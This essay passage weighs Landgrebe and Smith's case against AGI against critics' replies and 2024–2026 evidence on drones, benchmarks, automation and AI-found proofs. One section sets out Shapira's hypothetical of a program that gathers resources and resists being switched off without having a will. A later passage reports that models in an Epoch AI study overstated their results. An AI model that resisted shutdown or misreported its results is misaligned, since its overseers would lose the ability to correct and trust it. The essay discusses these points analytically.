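Rapaport argues that all thinking depends on partial models. He cites Brian Cantwell Smith (not the book's co-author), who argued in 1985 that a model has to leave out most of the world, because anyone who tried to take in everything would be unable to act. Another of Rapaport's examples is a balloonist, who wants to know the temperature of the air in the balloon. Knowing the position of every molecule would provide far more information, but it would only get in the way. Rapaport asks why a machine shouldn't manage with incomplete models if people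 do.

Landgrebe and Smith's definition of "adequate" doesn't require perfection, but some of what they write suggests that it does. Rapaport quotes them as saying that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI in natural environments, and that driverless cars need "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof". No human driver is that reliable. Rapaport would judge driverless cars by how many serious accidents they have, and would accept a car that had fewer overall even if some were of a new kind. His standard fits Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI, which requires a machine to cope about as well as people do.

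The moon comparison explains well what is wrong with A2, but it doesn't show that anyone has a way to build AGI. Rapaport himself thought in 2023 that neural networks trained on statistics would not be enough alone. He hoped to combine them with programs that reason explicitly about common sense, and suggested that an AGI might have to grow up among people, as Alan Turing proposed.

### Training for an open world

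Landgrebe and Smith have another argument that doesn't depend on A2. An AGI would have to act in a world full of complex systems, including other people. If no sample of such a world is representative, a trained machine will fail in situations its training didn't cover, regardless of its internal design.

They developed this argument in 2019 for conversation, which they consider necessary for AGI. They saw three obstacles: no known type of mathematical model fits human dialogue; dialogue varies as much as human culture does, so there can never be enough data; and the words alone don't contain what speakers leave unsaid. They thought more recordings wouldn't help much, because interviews are too stylised and requests to Siri or Alexa only show people talking to machines.

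Saba gives the example of driverless cars. Once there are many of them, they change the traffic, so data collected before they arrived no longer describe it. This can happen, but engineers can collect new data, and how much the problem matters depends on how fast the traffic changes, as with the casino's odds.

In the 2024 reply, the authors give a combinatorial version of the claim about data. They say that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy. If there are 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, four turns give 1,000⁴ = 10¹² conversations, which is more than the number of stars in the Milky Way. But a large number of cases doesn't make a task unlearnable. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a child who has seen a few dozen sums can add any pair, because one rule covers them all. Whether conversation can be learned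 depends on how much regularity it has, and counting possible conversations doesn't measure that.

People also learn to talk from a tiny sample of language. Someone who hears 15,000 words a day has heard about 110 million by the age of 20, far fewer than the trillions used to train a large LLM. Rapaport points out that humans have to cope with the same complex world, and asks whether we are supposed to have some mysterious ability that machines can't have.

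Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. In 2024 they took a similar definition from the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that an intelligent creature deals sensibly with a new situation at once, without trial and error. They say a machine can't, for example, silence a heckler with a witty reply.

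A speaker who responds to a heckler "without any preparation" has had decades of preparation, in the language and in the company of other people. If the phrase means only that he has never met this heckler before, trained systems also handle new cases, since almost any paragraph-long prompt is a sequence of words that the model has never seen. So the authors can't literally mean that machines won't cope with sequences "absent from their training material". They must mean new kinds of situations, and only tests can show how a given machine copes with those.

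In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith also say that no relevant training data could ever exist for practical intelligence, the unconscious skill that guides most of what we do. Although nobody can write down in enough detail how to ride a bicycle, a robot can generate its own data by trying to ride one and falling over, much as children do.

### Coupled to the world

Another possible answer to Rapaport's question is that people don't cope by computing at all. Simon attributes this view to Landgrebe and Smith. On his reading, they think people are dynamically coupled to their surroundings and that no computer can reproduce the coupling.

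The standard illustration is the governor that Watt fitted to his steam engines. Two weights spin with the engine. When it speeds up, they swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they drop and open the valve again. The governor keeps the speed steady without measuring it as a number or calculating anything.

Simon reconstructs the argument as follows. Some complex systems have no adequate model, yet we cope with them. If our brains were computers, we could cope with them only if we had adequate models of some of them. Therefore our brains are not computers.

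He replies that the argument depends on using "cope" in two senses. If coping means doing as well as we would with adequate models of the weather, markets and other people, we don't cope. We pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion, lose money on shares and elect con men. If it means only muddling through, as we do, simple rules of thumb that computers can follow may be enough. Even the governor, the best-known example of coupling, is a reliable device that an engineer can model, so it is a logic system in the authors' own sense.

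Simon seems to be right about this. Nonliving things can also be coupled to the world, as a thermostat is to the temperature of a room. Complexity isn't enough for intelligence either, as Simon observes, since a hurricane is complex but not intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith might reply that only a complex system can have the kind of coupling that intelligence needs, but they would still have to say what the brain's complexity contributes that a computer with sensors and motors couldn't.

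They don't answer this in their 2024 reply. They deny having made the argument in the book, and agree with Simon that it is flawed. They object to his talk of an "environmental niche" because, they say, human intelligence can apply itself to anything. They also call his first and third premises false, but the first, that some complex systems have no adequate model, is their own B2, so rejecting it is presumably a slip. To repair the argument, they advise no longer regarding the brain as a computer, which was supposed to be the argument's conclusion.

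### Will and consciousness

Simon ended his article by suggesting that computers might one day be better than us at seeking power, just as we are better at it than chimpanzees. Landgrebe and Smith replied that seeking power requires a will, which chimpanzees have but computers never can. Their 2023 paper again gives a mathematical reason, which is that nobody can model will or consciousness and so nobody can put them into a machine. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) adds that every AI application "rests on the intentions of human beings", and concludes that AI will not become uncontrollable.

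The inference is poor. People write programs on purpose, but they don't intend everything the programs do. Shapira mentions computer viruses from the early 2000s that are still spreading and doing damage. Somebody wrote each of them intentionally, but that doesn't give anybody a way to stop them.

Shapira says on Doom Debates that a dangerous AI "doesn't really need a will per se", though he is happy to call the ability to work backwards from a goal a will in a trivial sense. A chess program has no desire to win, but it already does something similar when it takes control of the centre of the board because that helps it win. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so a program that searched well enough over real-world plans might choose ones that secure them, even if nobody told it to.

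Landgrebe and Smith have a stock reply to definitions like Shapira's. In 2023 they compared such definitions to defining "flying" as moving in the air, then jumping up and down and shouting that one is flying. The joke works because jumping doesn't have the effects of flying, since the jumper lands within a second. But if a program without a will could gain resources and resist being switched off, its effects would be much the same as those of a program with one, so people trying to stop it wouldn't need to settle the philosophical question of whether to call what it had a "will".

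Shapira's examples don't show that such a program is possible, however. Viruses persist by copying themselves, not by outwitting anyone, and he assumes that going from a virus to something that can outsmart humanity is "a matter of degree". Landgrebe and Smith can deny that any machine will plan that well in an open world, but they would then be relying on their claims about training data and complex systems, and the lack of a will would add nothing to their argument.

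## What Landgrebe said machines cannot do, and what they do now

The argument from A1 to C contains no dated predictions. In the interview, Landgrebe also made four claims about what AI can't do, and these are specific enough to compare with what AI has done since. Shapira said on Doom Debates that he would normally ask someone so confident to name the least impressive thing they were 90% sure AI still wouldn't be able to do in two years. He thought Landgrebe had answered this unprompted, with a claim about weapons. The two years ended in September 2026.

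### Weapons and active perception

Landgrebe said in an interview that both armies in Ukraine depend on AI to turn signals from thousands of sensors into a picture of the battlefield. He thought attack was much harder for AI because an offensive weapon needs active perception, which means perceiving through movement. An animal that hears a noise turns its head towards it, then adjusts its movements to what it finds. He and Smith believe that nobody can model this mathematically, though he said engineers can approximate it "very poorly" in robots. He concluded that attack weapons "use less AI" and that the AI they use is more primitive.

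Shapira turned Landgrebe's claim into a prediction that AI "can't and won't be used as a war attack weapon", and said the news had probably refuted it already. Landgrebe hadn't said that, and had just granted that such weapons use some AI. A fairer test of his claim is whether a weapon can follow a moving target and hit it with nobody steering. Shapira suggested a similar test when he said he would be wrong if, years later, attack drones still always needed a person guiding them over a radio video link.

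By that test, Shapira was soon proved right. In October 2024 Reuters reported that, according to a Ukrainian deputy defence minister, dozens of locally made AI systems were helping drones reach their targets without a pilot. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimated that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%, largely because jamming the radio link no longer stops them. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would send Ukraine 33,000 AI guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

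These systems are less independent than the robot Shapira had in mind, which could hunt someone down as a soldier or a dog can. In most of the cases Bondar described, a person still chose the target and the software took over for the last part of the flight. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that armed groups in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but it didn't establish that any drone had picked out a person by itself.

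Landgrebe might still be right that armies use more AI for watching than for attacking, but his explanation is weaker. Since the 1950s, heat-seeking missiles have turned towards a target and corrected course as it moved, which is a simple kind of active perception as he described it. He can call this a poor approximation of what a hunting animal does, but it is good enough to kill people, so the lack of a full model doesn't keep AI out of attack weapons.

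### Understanding text and video

Landgrebe said that an AI applied to the interview would pick up only keywords and superficial patterns. He said machines would never understand texts, and that videos were harder still because a viewer has to interpret what people do as well as what they say. He concluded that the danger comes more from digitisation than from AI, because secret services can now store far more about us than the Stasi could, but interpreting it "still is human work". Shapira thought this view of AI was out of date even for 2024, and told listeners to give a chatbot some files and ask it to explain a scene or a joke.

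Landgrebe and Shapira were partly talking about different things, because "understanding" can mean performance, such as answering new questions about a text correctly, or a conscious grasp of what the text is about. Landgrebe and Smith meant the second in their 2023 reply to Anders Søgaard, who had argued that language models grasp how words relate to one another and could learn how words relate to things if they had sensors. Landgrebe and Smith answered that people mean something by a sentence because they have intentions. Once someone writes the sentence down, they argued, only traces of those intentions remain, in the arrangement of the words. They concluded that training captures this arrangement, so the model has only syntax, however convincing its output.

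If that is what understanding means, no test result could show that a machine has it, because a perfect answer would still be syntax. But a machine's lack of understanding in this sense doesn't support the conclusion about secret services, which need accurate summaries and don't care whether the software is conscious. The reply to Søgaard itself describes classification and translation as traditional statistical tasks that need no semantics, and sorting a million intercepted calls into harmless and suspicious ones is classification.

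Shapira makes the opposite mistake of treating good performance as proof that a machine grasps meaning. An LLM represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, Shapira says that these lists capture "the true essence of meaning", and that 30,000 of these numbers are about as good an understanding of love as there is. He admits that he is no expert in linear algebra or neuroscience, and cites an AI's answer that his view is plausible. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that a record of how people use the word "love" is what they call syntax, and nothing Shapira says there rules this out.

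In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) thinks that whether we take a machine to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. He adds that the verdict depends on who is judging. A casual user having a friendly conversation may accept a chatbot as intelligent when an expert who probed it would not. He also warns that LLMs' answers are still not trustworthy.

There is now strong evidence that AI performs well on text. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, estimates that in October 2026 its agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) completed 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks its staff gave them, without further help. An agent that picked up only keywords from its instructions couldn't do that. AI models still have weaknesses, such as scoring philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people when tested by METR, a non-profit that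 tests AI models, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The Video-MMMU benchmark tests video understanding with questions about recorded lectures. Human experts score about 74%, and Google reported in November 2025 that its Gemini 3 Pro model scored 87.6%. Lectures are easier to interpret than Landgrebe's example of a film scene, because lecturers explain themselves in words and slides, whereas much of the meaning of a film scene lies in how people behave. Gemini's score is still hard to reconcile with his statement that machine interpretation of videos is "impossible".

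### Less than 10% of white-collar work

Landgrebe expects much more automation of manual work. For white-collar work he put the potential "below 10%", and said that AI would not revolutionise office jobs. He didn't say whether he meant 10% of tasks, working hours or jobs. The same amount of automation can lead to different job losses. If AI takes over 30% of the hours in an office of ten people, the employer can keep seven of them and get the same work done, or keep all ten and get about 43% more done (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Since Landgrebe spoke of potential, the share of work that machines can do seems a better test of his claim than the share of jobs lost.

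The closest measure of that share is an estimate by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that the estimate weights tasks by how long they would take people, and that "leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. The estimate calls for caution because Claude supplied some of the ratings, but it would have to be far too high for the true share to be under 10%.

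OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it doesn't mean that agents do 46% of the research. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the success rate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%, up from 13% in March. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes, researchers may also have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March may not be due only to better agents.

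METR measures models by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025. They found that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

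A tenfold rise in time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive than it looked, but not the recent growth, which is all above 30 minutes.

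Real work is also messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Landgrebe and Smith would expect such a gap, since they think machines perform badly outside the conditions of their training. Even with this gap, AI still does a substantial amount of the work.

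All this concerns AI companies, whose staff are unusually keen on AI and work mostly with code. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of people using OpenAI's Codex agent grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and grew fastest outside software development. At OpenAI, the typical employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much text with AI in June 2026 as in November 2025, though this measures the volume of text rather than useful work. Nobody seems to have a figure for lawyers, accountants and managers in general that would settle whether Landgrebe's 10% is too low.

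There is much less evidence of lost jobs. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, reported that call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries as chatbots spread, though that alone doesn't prove chatbots caused it. But the industry's association in the Philippines says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

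Shapira has done worse than Landgrebe here. In 2023 he predicted that AI would raise US unemployment by at least two percentage points by mid-2025. The rate in June 2025 was 4.1%, about half a point above its 2023 average. Shapira admits that the forecast failed, but when he asks himself whether he will update, he answers "Nope". He instead extended the deadline by two years, adding that it might take up to five. The extension doesn't correct his original mistake, which was to generalise from friends whose companies had replaced staff with chatbots to the whole labour market, where people who lose one job often find another.

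### Creativity and the proofs of 2026

Landgrebe said AI "cannot be creative" and can "just automate repetitiveness". A clear counterexample would be something new and valuable that a machine produced without copying it or getting it from its users. Mathematics is a good place to look for one, because the answer to an open problem can't be in the training data.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

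By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that if a map given by polynomials stretches or shrinks volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. One can easily check a counterexample by calculating the factor and confirming that the map sends two given points to the same place. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, considered it highly unlikely that brute force would have found this one.

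Then on 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that a flow that starts out smooth, under a smooth outside force, can still reach infinite speed in a finite time. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

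How much of the idea came from the machine is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which needs no outside force. They wrote it with a great deal of help from AI.

These proofs establish that certain solutions to the equations exist. They don't help anybody predict where the next eddy in a river will form, and a solution that reaches infinite speed no longer describes real water, which never does. The proofs therefore don't affect B2, even though turbulence is Landgrebe's favourite example of something mathematics can't handle. They are, however, strong evidence against what he said about creativity.

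He and Smith could answer that a proof is a purely formal object. In 2023 they remarked that nobody credits theorem-proving software with understanding its formulas, and a program that lists every possible proof will eventually reach any provable theorem. But with ten options at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible proofs of 100 steps, far too many to try. The program has to pick out the promising ones, and that is a large part of what we call creativity in a mathematician. The results still contain mistakes. The Rundown AI reported that the day after OpenAI released a large batch of them in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

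Models have done much worse at inventing things in AI research. Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one that the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

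One likely reason for the contrast is that a computer can check a proof, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from its failures. There is no quick way to check whether a research direction is worth a year's work. The contrast may be fading, though. When researchers at OpenAI discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people, but they said Codex had helped to produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

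### How the authors explain present systems

Landgrebe and Smith finished their latest paper on 9 October 2026, a month after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but they don't discuss the proof or any of the year's other mathematical results. They describe LLMs as partial models and attribute the models' high test scores to bad tests. They argue that questions and answers leak into the training data and developers tune their models to whatever people measure, so the scores become less and less reliable as a measure of ability.

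There is a lot of truth in this. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored around 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after finding that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. It also audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

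But only the leaked answers would make a model's score too high, since tests that rejected correct solutions would lower it. Landgrebe and Smith add that leading models scored only about 23% on a newer version, SWE-bench Pro, when it came out. They acknowledge that its tasks are also harder, but don't mention that scores soon rose, with OpenAI reporting 55.6% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

They say in the main text that error rates in AI-written software are very high, and cite outages at Amazon in March 2026. But in a footnote to the same passage, they call LLMs "very effective and efficient" for programming if people review the output carefully. In a recent podcast interview, Landgrebe also discussed where AI works in medicine and software and where it fails catastrophically. The show notes list surveillance among "the real dangers", which is hard to reconcile with what he said about secret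 services in 2024.

His host on that podcast objected, much as Fredkin did with his remark about feathers, that an AI could surpass people without any real understanding. Showing that benchmarks are flawed doesn't answer this objection, and Landgrebe and Smith don't claim that it does. They concede that flaws in a test don't show that a model lacks the ability being tested, and that models make measurable progress on tests that resist contamination.

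### Does the thesis still make a forecast?

Landgrebe and Smith predict in the paper that machines will fail if evaluators keep renewing their tests with material that was absent from training. They say this is "already obvious" from a 2025 Apple study, in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues gave puzzles to models that reason step by step before answering.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small stacks and failed on large ones. But the solution is in countless textbooks, so it was certainly in the models' training data. Adding disks makes the answer longer, since *n* disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. The study shows that those models were unreliable over long sequences of steps, which is a real weakness but different from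 failing at something new.

The prediction is also hard to test, because Landgrebe and Smith give no date and no score that would count as coping. A few paragraphs earlier, they say they are confident that any test of this kind of reliability will itself become a target for developers. If so, they could attribute any success to tuning, and no result from the renewed tests they expect to support their prediction could refute it.

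They could fix this by naming a type of task, a level of performance and a year. Landgrebe's remark about white-collar work was vague, but it at least included a number.
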